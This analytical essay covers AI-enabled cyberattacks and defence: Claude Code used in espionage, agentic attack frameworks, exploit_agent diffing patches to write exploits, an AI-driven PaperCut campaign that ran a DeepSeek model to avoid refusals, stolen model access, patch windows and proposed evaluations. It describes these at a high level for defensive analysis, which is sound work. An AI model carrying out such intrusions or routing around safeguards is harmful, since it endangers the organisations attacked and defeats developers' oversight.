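Anthropic's own account describes a larger human role. The company estimated that its coding agent, Claude Code, did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets, built the harness and approved the move from scouting to exploitation. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a few. Somebody also had to check the model's results, which included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work and public information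 presented as secret.

The 80–90% figure probably understates the humans' importance. A model that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the actions, while choosing the target counts as only one, even though all the others depend on it.

Outside researchers had doubts about Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that spies could get such reliable work out of a model that often refused or misled everyone else. The missing indicators are the more serious problem, because without them nobody outside Anthropic could confirm how large or successful the campaign was. But state-backed spies could break into companies long before they had Claude, so even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, the model mainly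 saved them labour.

### From assistant to operator

Google's threat intelligence group, which draws on the work of Google's incident response firm Mandiant, has reported on criminal use of AI every few months. The February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that in late 2025 AI was making attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google's discovery of it "may have prevented that from happening". The Reuters analysis that reported the sceptics' claim also mentioned this case, which is a possible counterexample. It isn't a very strong one, because well-resourced criminals were using zero-days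 before they had AI.

Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes another case from the spring, in which one person, probably after money, broke into a cloud environment. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions for agents to build and run a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours.

By the autumn, attackers had moved on to ready-made agents. The 16 November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who deploy several agents together instead of putting questions to a chatbot. Many use free, open-source frameworks built for penetration testing, such as ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. These are harnesses of the kind described earlier. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that they can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and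 change tactics in response to the target. On 13 November, the FBI had warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and energy and defence companies.

OhmyNews (2026) adds that attackers used CAIRN in intrusions aimed at the American aerospace industry, and that one attacker used a modified PentAGI to scout organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Google also found signs that a group linked to China was building its own framework. Google rated the overall threat "level 5", meaning that AI carries out several stages of an attack while at least one human operator is still involved.

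OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) reports how quickly attackers moved in two cases. The security company Kaspersky studied attacks that used CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The intruders established themselves in two minutes and took three to four days to gain control of the network. Microsoft detected agents that searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed access keys and took data from its cloud service within five minutes of finding one.

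These attackers took three to four days, several times longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15 hours on Zero Energy, which was presumably much better defended than a typical school. They may have used weaker models, or people may have paused the attack between steps. Either way, a school that checked its alerts once a day would have had several chances to stop them.

### The first fully automated case

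Google found the system that made headlines, exploit_agent, on a server that the attackers had accidentally left open to the internet. The system consisted of several agents connected to both commercial frontier models and local models.

When the maker of a popular web program releases an update, exploit_agent compares the new code with the old to find the flaw the update fixes. It then writes an exploit for that flaw and uses it to attack websites that haven't installed the update. According to Help Net Security, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

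*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) uses the description "fully automated", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. People set up the system, and somebody presumably decided what to do with the websites it got into. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to hijacked websites, so the stolen data stored with them doesn't show that the attackers used exploit_agent to get in. A label in one file described it as a "pilot". The comments in that file were in Russian, which is some evidence of who wrote it but not much evidence of who they were working for.

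The word "discovery" can also mislead, because an attacker can tell from an update roughly where to look. That makes the task more like AISLE's test of whether models could recognise a flaw than like a search through millions of lines of code. The flaws exploit_agent looked for already had fixes, so they were not zero-days. Skilled attackers have worked backwards from updates for years, but software can now do it continuously for many programs at once. This matters most to organisations that are slow to install updates.

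OKDiario reports that Google expects attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, which suggests that Google doesn't think such attacks are routine yet.

### Twenty-two zero-days in August

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit. The average rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, so August accounts for most of the increase.

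Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady average of 11 a month, fewer than one month in 400 would have 22 or more. But they don't turn up independently, because one attacker may use several together, as one did in August with two flaws in PaperCut, a printer-management program.

AI could have caused the jump, but Google's figures don't show how many zero-days attackers found or exploited with AI. Defenders also have better tools than they did a year ago, so they may be noticing attacks they would once have missed. And software makers now fix flaws so quickly that an attacker who has been saving a zero-day has good reason to use it before it's fixed.

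The count for September and October would help show whether August started a trend. British officials were still cautious in early November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), by the journalist Alexander Martin, reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities.

AI has produced many exploits that don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, according to Help Net Security, and defenders had to check each one.

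### Stolen access

Attackers have also stolen access to AI models. In several cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, intruders broke into a company's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense. The charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

The thieves resell this access through underground shops for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At the lowest price, the 73 million tokens of a typical Zero Energy run would cost about $7, though presumably with a much weaker model than Astra. This trade weakens developers' identity checks because the accounts belong to real customers. The model's refusals and filters still apply, unless the customer had permission for fewer restrictions.

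### "Agentic offensive frameworks"

The NCSC calls tools such as ARTEX "agentic offensive frameworks". On 24 November, the agency described in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) how attackers had been using them since September. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents, and that attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. ARTEX was also reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

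The attackers got in through ordinary weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked passwords, unchanged default passwords, badly configured cloud systems and poorly protected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). At Pellow Garden Furniture, an ARTEX-like tool would find the password the contractor left in the shared folder.

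The NCSC said the tools provide "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", yet it also credited them with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift is in how thoroughly attackers can search. A person could have tried every interface on every server a company owns, but hardly anyone would have bothered for an ordinary target. The frameworks search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run, so a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The agency thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

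According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, so November's figure was more than six times the monthly average for that period. The underlying numbers are missing, so the comparison could be seven reports against six or 700 against 600. For scale, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of all kinds of cyberattack in the year to August, or about 150 a month, according to ITPro. The NCSC judged 80 of the year's incidents to be nationally significant.

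Some of the November increase may come from organisations getting better at recognising these frameworks. The FBI, Google and the NCSC all published warnings about them that month, so organisations knew what to look for and what to call it. I doubt this explains most of the increase, since the NCSC had seen a rise from September, before any of those warnings.

The security company Infrawatch has found these frameworks running on 8,105 machines connected to the internet. That is an upper limit on the number of machines attackers are using, and the true number is probably much lower, because many people use the frameworks legitimately to test their own systems.

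### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people in Britain, took its online services down as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that it had suffered a deliberate attack, according to AsiaOne's *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued, but the services were still down on 1 December.

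The evidence that AI played a part is thin. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI use, as Martin reports that day's statement in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026).

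ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) lists several basic facts that are still unknown: how the attackers got in, who they were, which agency judged that they had used AI, and whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the intrusion alone. The department has found no evidence that it lost customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information. Canada's government made a similar claim of an AI-enabled attack on its own networks the same day, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) points out that neither government has shown its evidence.

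The shutdown is better evidence about the defence than about the attackers. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio praised the department for acting quickly, but told ITPro, in *DWP cyber attack*, that shutting systems down is often a sign of limited containment. An organisation that can't tell how far an intruder has moved has to switch everything off.

### Why is it so hard to tell whether attackers used AI?

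Speed is weak evidence of AI because attackers have used fast automated scripts for decades. Suppose a quarter of all attacks involve AI, and 90% of those look unusually fast, compared with 30% of the rest. A fast-looking attack would then have only a 50% chance of involving AI. These numbers are invented, but anyone who infers AI from speed has to assume something about how often ordinary attacks look just as fast. Kaiser's point about ransomware suggests they do fairly often. The government may have better evidence than speed, and would have good reasons not to reveal it during an investigation.

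The best-documented cases come disproportionately from careless attackers and from people who used a closed model that its developer was monitoring. The victim of an attack sees logins, commands and network traffic, but not what produced them. The developer of a closed model sees the prompts, but often not whether the attack worked. If the attacker runs an open model on a rented machine, no developer sees anything. Investigators learn more when an attacker makes a mistake, as the operators of exploit_agent did by leaving their server open.

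The same bias affects what we know about stealth. Google says that today's frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC also finds them noisy and easy to detect. This reasonably describes the attacks they have detected, but attackers who run the same tools slowly and carefully would be less likely to appear in either organisation's records. Nobody can count the unseen attacks, but there may be few of them, because the tests described earlier suggest that models are fairly poor at evading detection.

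"AI-assisted" is also a loose category, covering both a gang that had a chatbot correct the grammar of a deceptive email and a framework that ran an intrusion from start to finish. The UK's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so the number of reports will probably rise when it takes effect, even if the number of attacks doesn't.

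Most of the organisations that publish this evidence gain something from it. On the day of its November report, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promotes its own AI defence product alongside the findings. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that organisations must embrace "agentic defense" or risk falling behind. But he also said that attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). That is a less frightening claim than Google could have made to sell its product. The NCSC has no product to sell, but it has for years told organisations to get the basics right, and it might be quick to see confirmation of that advice. Its assessments also draw partly on classified intelligence, as the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains, so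 outsiders can't fully check them.

### Has the Reuters claim held up?

So far, attackers have mostly used AI to make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, according to both the NCSC and Google. This is close to what the practitioners expected. No attack made public since May clearly needed a model as good as Mythos Preview.

But the claim was about what would happen if attackers had such a model, and for most of this period few of them did. GLM-5.3, the first downloadable model to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, became available by early September, so the claim has had perhaps three months of real testing rather than six. The NCSC's "marked rise" also began in September, but this may be a coincidence, and attackers were already using ARTEX in August.

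Whether an operation was out of reach before AI also depends on the attacker. A good intelligence agency could already turn a software update into a working exploit. The people behind exploit_agent left their server, their tools and their victims' data open to anyone on the internet, which doesn't suggest great skill. If they could not have written those exploits themselves, AI let them carry out an operation that had been beyond them, and their case is the best evidence yet against the claim.

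## Can defenders close the paths in time?

The system that Google found on the open server, exploit_agent, worked from fixes that software makers had already published, so it could only harm websites that hadn't installed them. Defenders can stop attacks like this without matching the model's skill, provided they install each fix before the attacker targets them.

### The race after a flaw is found

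Somebody who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual timetable, which gives maintainers 90 days before the finder publishes the details. If the maintainers release a fix sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the release so that users have time to install it.

A fix reveals much of what the finder is holding back, because an attacker can compare the old and new code, as exploit_agent did. Security researchers call a flaw an n-day once the software's maker has released a fix that some machines still lack. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, a model searching for an n-day has far less to read than one searching for a zero-day, because it needs little more than the two versions and the maker's notes. The 45 days of silence therefore offer less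 protection than they used to, and security depends on the patch window, the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a particular machine.

### PaperCut, August 2026

PaperCut makes print management software, and many of its customers are schools and universities. On Thursday 27 August, before it had a fix, it warned customers that someone was breaking into their servers and told them to allow web access to the program only from trusted addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026), the intruders were combining two zero-days. PaperCut released emergency fixes on Friday and a second, stronger set later that day.

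GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, has reconstructed the actions of another attacker, probably a Russian speaker. This attacker started on Monday 31 August, four days after the warning, by downloading PaperCut's advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the fix. About 70 minutes later, the attacker was testing exploits that AI had helped to write. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into the first organisation, in Australia, and a little over two hours after that controlled its whole domain.

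On Tuesday morning, the attacker set hundreds of agents on a list of targets. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By Wednesday afternoon, they had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex harness but used a model from DeepSeek, so the refusals OpenAI trains into its own models didn't apply. The attacker didn't fully control the agents. GreyNoise's figures include 20 servers in countries on the attacker's list of places to avoid.

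The table compares three organisations that install the fix at different speeds. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the attacker started work as soon as the fix came out and again needed just under 18 hours to launch the mass campaign.

| Time to install the fix | Date installed | Exposure to the actual campaign of 1–2 September | Exposure if the attacker had started at once |
|---|---|---|---|
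| 12 hours | 28 or 29 August | None, if the fix works | None, with about 6 hours to spare |
| 4 days | 1 September | Possibly the first few hours | A little over 3 days |
| 30 days | 27 September | All of it | About 29 days |

The organisation that took four days to install the fix was lucky that the attacker waited, perhaps because of the weekend or other work. Most of the delay before the campaign was not spent writing the exploit. The next attacker may start sooner, and one targeting a particular victim could have broken in within four hours of the fix's release, well before even the fastest of the three organisations had installed it.

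A four-day delay is also more understandable than it sounds, because the fix came out on a Friday and the following Monday was a public holiday in England. An English school that installed it on the next working day would have started at about the same time as the agents.

Speed alone wasn't quite enough, because the first fixes were incomplete. Researchers soon found ways around them, and by 1 September PaperCut had released a third version. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) warned that customers who had installed only the first or second were still not fully protected. The 12-hour organisation therefore had to patch three times in about five days, on a program it may have needed for the start of term.

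### What patching can't do

Before 28 August there was no patch to install, so all three organisations were equally exposed to the original intruders. Zero-days are rare compared with the thousands of flaws that become public each year, but an organisation can still be hit by one. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023.

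Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that the security company Huntress was tracking, 47% ran versions so old that PaperCut had released no fix for them. Their owners had to upgrade the whole program before they could get the fix. Even an organisation with an excellent procedure for urgent updates can be in this position.

PaperCut's first piece of advice, to restrict who could reach the server, did help against the zero-days. An attacker can't use a flaw in a program it can't connect to, whether or not anyone has found the flaw. In the later AI campaign, a web filter run by the internet company Cloudflare also protected at least one target.

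### Breaking the path after the first step

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to assume that an attacker will get in. The aim is then to prevent one break-in from giving access to anything important.

Suppose an attacker has a zero-day in the website software at Pellow Garden Furniture, the invented company from earlier. The first step, which used to work half the time, now always works. The rest of the path needs the reused password (60%) and the contractor's password in the shared folder (80%), so the attacker reaches the payroll 48% of the time. Pellow can't fix the flaw, but it can change the other odds:

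- It separates the web server from the office network, so that a password stolen from the server rarely works on staff computers. If that step now succeeds 10% of the time, the whole path succeeds 8% of the time.
- It deletes the shared password and gives the contractor administrator rights only for the hours when he needs them. If that cuts the next step from 80% to 20%, the path succeeds 2% of the time. The route through the deceptive email falls from 16% to 4% as well.
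- It pays somebody to watch for intruders. If they catch and stop half of all attempts at each of those two steps, the path through the website succeeds about once in 200 attempts.

These numbers are invented, and real defences often fail together, as when an attacker uses one stolen account to enter the network and switch off the alarms. But the direction of the effect is realistic. A flaw that nobody can fix has become much less useful to the attacker, and Pellow didn't need to know that the flaw existed.

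The PaperCut campaign shows what happens without these layers. The agents took control of the whole domain at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise concludes that hardening still matters, but the low number is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the attacker didn't follow up every break-in. How the agents took over those 12 is more informative. Some organisations had left a powerful account's credentials where an intruder on the print server could collect them. Others had never fixed two Windows flaws catalogued in 2021. At the rest, the print software had administrator rights over the domain or ran on the server that controlled it. None of these faults was PaperCut's, and the organisations could have corrected all of them before August.

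### Detection has to be quick, and recovery thorough

When the agents succeeded in taking over a domain, they needed between five and 144 minutes, and at one American high school they needed seven. A security team that takes half an hour to check an alert and disconnect a machine would have stopped the slowest of these attacks but not the fastest. Software that isolates a machine automatically can do better, and PaperCut reported that endpoint protection had done this to some of the original intruders.

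On Zero Energy, by contrast, the fastest run took more than five hours and a typical one took 15. The comparison is rough because the models and networks were different, but it suggests that much of the value of hardening is the time it gives defenders. Separating networks and limiting privileges slows an attack from minutes to hours, which is long enough for a human team to respond.

How well a frontier model would cope with such a team is unknown. Zero Energy had no defenders, and nobody seems to have published a test of the best models against a skilled team trying to stop them. The closest is probably AgentCyberRange, where some networks had an operator who reacted to suspicious behaviour, but its models are older than Astra. Today's criminal frameworks are noisy, which helps defenders, but Google expects such attacks to become stealthier and more automated, according to TechRadar's *Google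 claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. Defenders can also automate. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, proposes using models to investigate alerts and respond to attacks, as well as to harden systems beforehand.

If detection fails, recovery limits the damage. An organisation with good backups can rebuild its systems instead of paying a ransom, provided it has tested them. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that organisations should also agree in advance who may order a shutdown that interrupts services. An attack that takes minutes leaves no time to find the right manager. Backups alone would not have been enough at the organisations whose domains the attacker took over. The attacker had copied the stored credentials for the entire domain, so restoring the servers without changing those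 passwords would have let the attacker back in.

### What have defenders gained from the models?

Defenders can also try to remove flaws before attackers find them, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. Some of its partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were serious, and thought it had fewer false alarms than with human testers.

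Far fewer of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software have been repaired. By 22 May, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported flaws to 281 of them, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Openwall (2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) re-examined the company's public records nearly five months after Glasswing began.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
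|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic's detailed ledger lists fewer fixes than its dashboard does. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the discrepancy he describes. Even by the dashboard's count, Anthropic sent maintainers roughly three new reports for every fix.

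Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noticed in the spring that almost nothing had been patched and thought there was "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic had given fairly ordinary reasons: most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some fixes are released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 421 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, only about a quarter of those reports had led to a fix when their 90 days were up or nearly up.

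Maintainers' lack of time is probably the main cause. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Someone also has to check each finding first, and the model overstates severity. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The ledger also contains 245 findings that Anthropic withdrew, which Garrity takes as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its checked findings are real. However, a finding can be real without being something the project considers a security problem.

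Companies move much faster when they fix their own code and don't have to persuade a volunteer to look at a report. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. This suggests that paying maintainers for their time would now improve open-source security more than a model that finds more bugs would.

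OpenAI's trusted access scheme, Daybreak, is harder to judge because there seems to be no public count of what its members have found, checked and fixed, although the company has published some impressive discoveries. Anthropic's records are messy, but they at least show outsiders how few of the discoveries they list have made anyone safer.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Schneier argues that defenders have the edge for now because they don't have to build an exploit. His argument works best for a company like Cloudflare, which owns its code and can change it the same day. It is much weaker once a fix is public and thousands of other organisations have to install it. Attackers can then find the bug with little effort, and building the exploit, which was supposed to be the hard part, took a little over an hour in the PaperCut case. Defenders still have to install the fix on machines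 they may have forgotten they own, and a model that is good at finding bugs does little to speed up that administrative work.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the advantage to shift over time. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

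A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss, which is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. When both sides search poorly, better tools mostly find flaws the other side doesn't know about, which helps attackers, but when both search very well, defenders miss hardly any flaws.

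But this holds only if finding a flaw protects everybody. If fixes are written and installed in time for only a share *s* of the flaws defenders find, attackers can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if every fix arrives in time | Usable flaws if half of the fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

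If the share is a half or less, the balance never shifts in the defenders' favour, and every improvement in the tools leaves attackers with more to use. The real situation may be worse, because published fixes reveal flaws that attackers hadn't found.

The model understates defenders' chances by assuming that they and attackers search for flaws independently. Both sides increasingly use similar AI models, which probably find many of the same flaws, so attackers will have fewer to themselves than the model assumes. Evidence of this overlap is limited, but Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. The overlap only helps if the fixes get installed, and installation is still the bottleneck.

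A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI suggests that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will then come from work where people still add something, such as niche skills or recruiting insiders. That may well describe contests between intelligence agencies. It is less relevant to a school that runs an old print server and has neither the tools nor the people.

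The NCSC has forecast that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. This seems more useful than an overall verdict on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, because models can make Cloudflare safer while making a small college less safe.

### Good advice that people don't follow

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh published recommendations for organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he advised them to disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, know who owns each remaining system, and fix flaws in those systems within hours. He also advised them to take offline any old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, protect administrators' accounts, and practise isolating and restoring what an intruder has damaged.

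Acting on the list would have stopped most of the PaperCut damage, and the list matches how attackers usually get in. According to ITPro, the agency's annual report traced 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes: flaws in internet-facing programs, deceptive messages, misused accounts and remote access services. Defending those routes will help whether or not the attacker has an AI model.

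The risk looks manageable in that people know what to do, but they may not do it. In the energy industry, some equipment was built before anyone imagined connecting it to the internet, and its owners can't safely update or easily replace it. Thornton, who has worked in security for over 20 years, told ITPro he finds it frustrating to still be talking about default passwords. If two decades of warnings haven't got rid of those, most organisations seem unlikely to start repairing everything within hours in 2027.

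The AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter on 27 August, the day PaperCut issued its first warning. The letter had more than 100 signatories, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported. In the text, available in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the companies ask every organisation to treat security as an emergency that gives way only to critical business operations. They want governments to pay for the defence of hospitals, water utilities and local authorities, and AI companies to provide access, money and practical help.

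The signatories have an interest in this, since several of them sell the models they want defenders to use. Their diagnosis is still reasonable, and it agrees with the NCSC's. But as TechInformed points out, the letter contains no deadlines or binding commitments. Its demands also fall most heavily on the organisations least able to meet them. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers in the PaperCut campaign and 7 of the 12 lost domains, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to who buys the software. A school with one technician can't keep someone on call to install a fix released on a Friday night. Subsidised access to a model would help the school a little, but it mostly needs someone with time to replace the old server.

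## What evidence would settle the question?

Replacing old servers in thousands of schools would be expensive, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much damage attackers would otherwise do. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

Expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. About 20 attacks succeed, so the expected loss is $20 million. If attackers make five times as many attempts, the expected loss rises to $100 million. Defences that cut the success rate to 0.4% would bring it back to $20 million.

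Cheaper attacks can raise the expected loss without any new capability, because more attempts become profitable. Suppose a criminal earns $30,000 from each successful attack and 2% of attempts succeed. An attempt then brings in $600 on average, so it isn't worth making if it costs $1,000 in labor. If an agent can do the same work for $100, the attempt becomes profitable even though it is no more likely to succeed.

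The formula also shows that any one test measures only a small part of the risk. Zero Energy is evidence only about the chance of success, and only for an intruder already inside a network that nobody is monitoring.

### What do quantitative risk models find?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, used four factors instead of three because it split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. To estimate the chance of success, it divided each attack into steps and multiplied the chances of completing each step.

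The researchers first used incident reports, case studies and security companies' figures, mostly from the previous two or three years, to model a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The next step was to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

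With the best AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The expected loss fell for elite espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers, but the fall is probably at least partly an artefact, because they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses from the average.

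The weakest inputs are the quantities, such as the number of attackers. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors is double its true value, the expected loss is 16 times its true value.

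Better data would be hard to get because attackers don't publish their failures and victims can only report the attacks they notice. The two benchmarks don't measure how well AI deceives people, even though phishing was the scenario with the largest increase. The calculation also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which overstates the risk from a closed model whose safeguards work.

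Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, because the AI they considered solved 55% of one benchmark and 12.5% of the other, and the Astra models came out about a year later. The structure of their analysis is still useful. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single measurement would remove most of it.

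### A range with defenders

The most useful experiment would probably be to repeat Zero Energy with a security operations team. The team would work its usual shifts, deal with ordinary false alarms and not know when an attack was coming. In half of the runs, the testers would tell the agent to avoid detection. They would record whether the agent reached its goal, when the team noticed it, and how long the team then took to cut it off. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes this last measure, "detection-to-containment latency", as one of five criteria for judging the security of AI in critical infrastructure. Skilled human hackers should attack the same network, to show whether the agent is more dangerous than the attackers the team already faces.

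A dozen runs wouldn't be enough for a reassuring result. Even if the team stopped all 12, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence. Stopping 30 out of 30 would lower that limit to about 10%.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a partial precedent, in which AI agents attacked and defended in 23 matches. Twelve ended in draws, and the agents were better at finding and fixing flaws than at breaking in. But the comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind today's best models. Fixing a flaw in a small competition system also differs from spotting an intruder among thousands of legitimate users.

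### Starting from outside

According to Mathur, AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI also plans to test other companies' models.

Starting some attempts outside the network and others inside it would give two success rates that can be multiplied. If a model gets in on 25% of outside attempts and reaches the goal on 90% of inside attempts, its chance of doing both is about 22.5%. The outside attempts would still test only technical ways in unless AISI adds people, because Zero Energy has no real users to deceive. A model that failed there might still get into a company whose staff open attachments. Many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails, and researchers could use these drills to measure how often a model gets in by deceiving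 people.

### Testing with the safeguards on

OpenAI counts how often Astra refuses individual requests, but an attacker cares about whether a whole attack works. To measure that, testers with ordinary accounts would attempt attacks on a cyber range with the developer's usual filters and bans in place. They would record how many attacks they completed, how many hours of expert work each took and how many accounts they lost.

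A second group of equally skilled testers should attack the same range with the best open-weight model. If the first group did no better than the second, the safeguards would have removed the frontier model's whole advantage. That is the most the developer's safeguards could achieve, since attackers can always switch to the open model.

### Uplift trials

To measure uplift, researchers would run a controlled trial with beginners, working security testers and elite specialists. All participants would have internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group would also get a frontier model. Everyone would attack the same cyber range for the same number of days, and the researchers would compare how many in each half finished, how long they took and how far the rest got.

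Biologists have run trials like this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which is about help with chemical, biological and other weapons, lists two that seem to conflict. In one, 57 novices worked on computer-based tasks, and AI made their answers about four times as accurate. In the other, 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to the main outcome but helped modestly at intermediate stages. Better answers evidently don't always lead to a finished job. They may do so more often in hacking, which is mostly done at a keyboard.

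The published evidence on hacking seems much thinner. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI hacking framework on five competition challenges and solved four. But the engineer was the only participant and also one of the researchers, and the study didn't compare the result with the same person working without AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses competition challenges as a stand-in for uplift, but the models attempt them alone, so the results don't measure how much a model helps a person.

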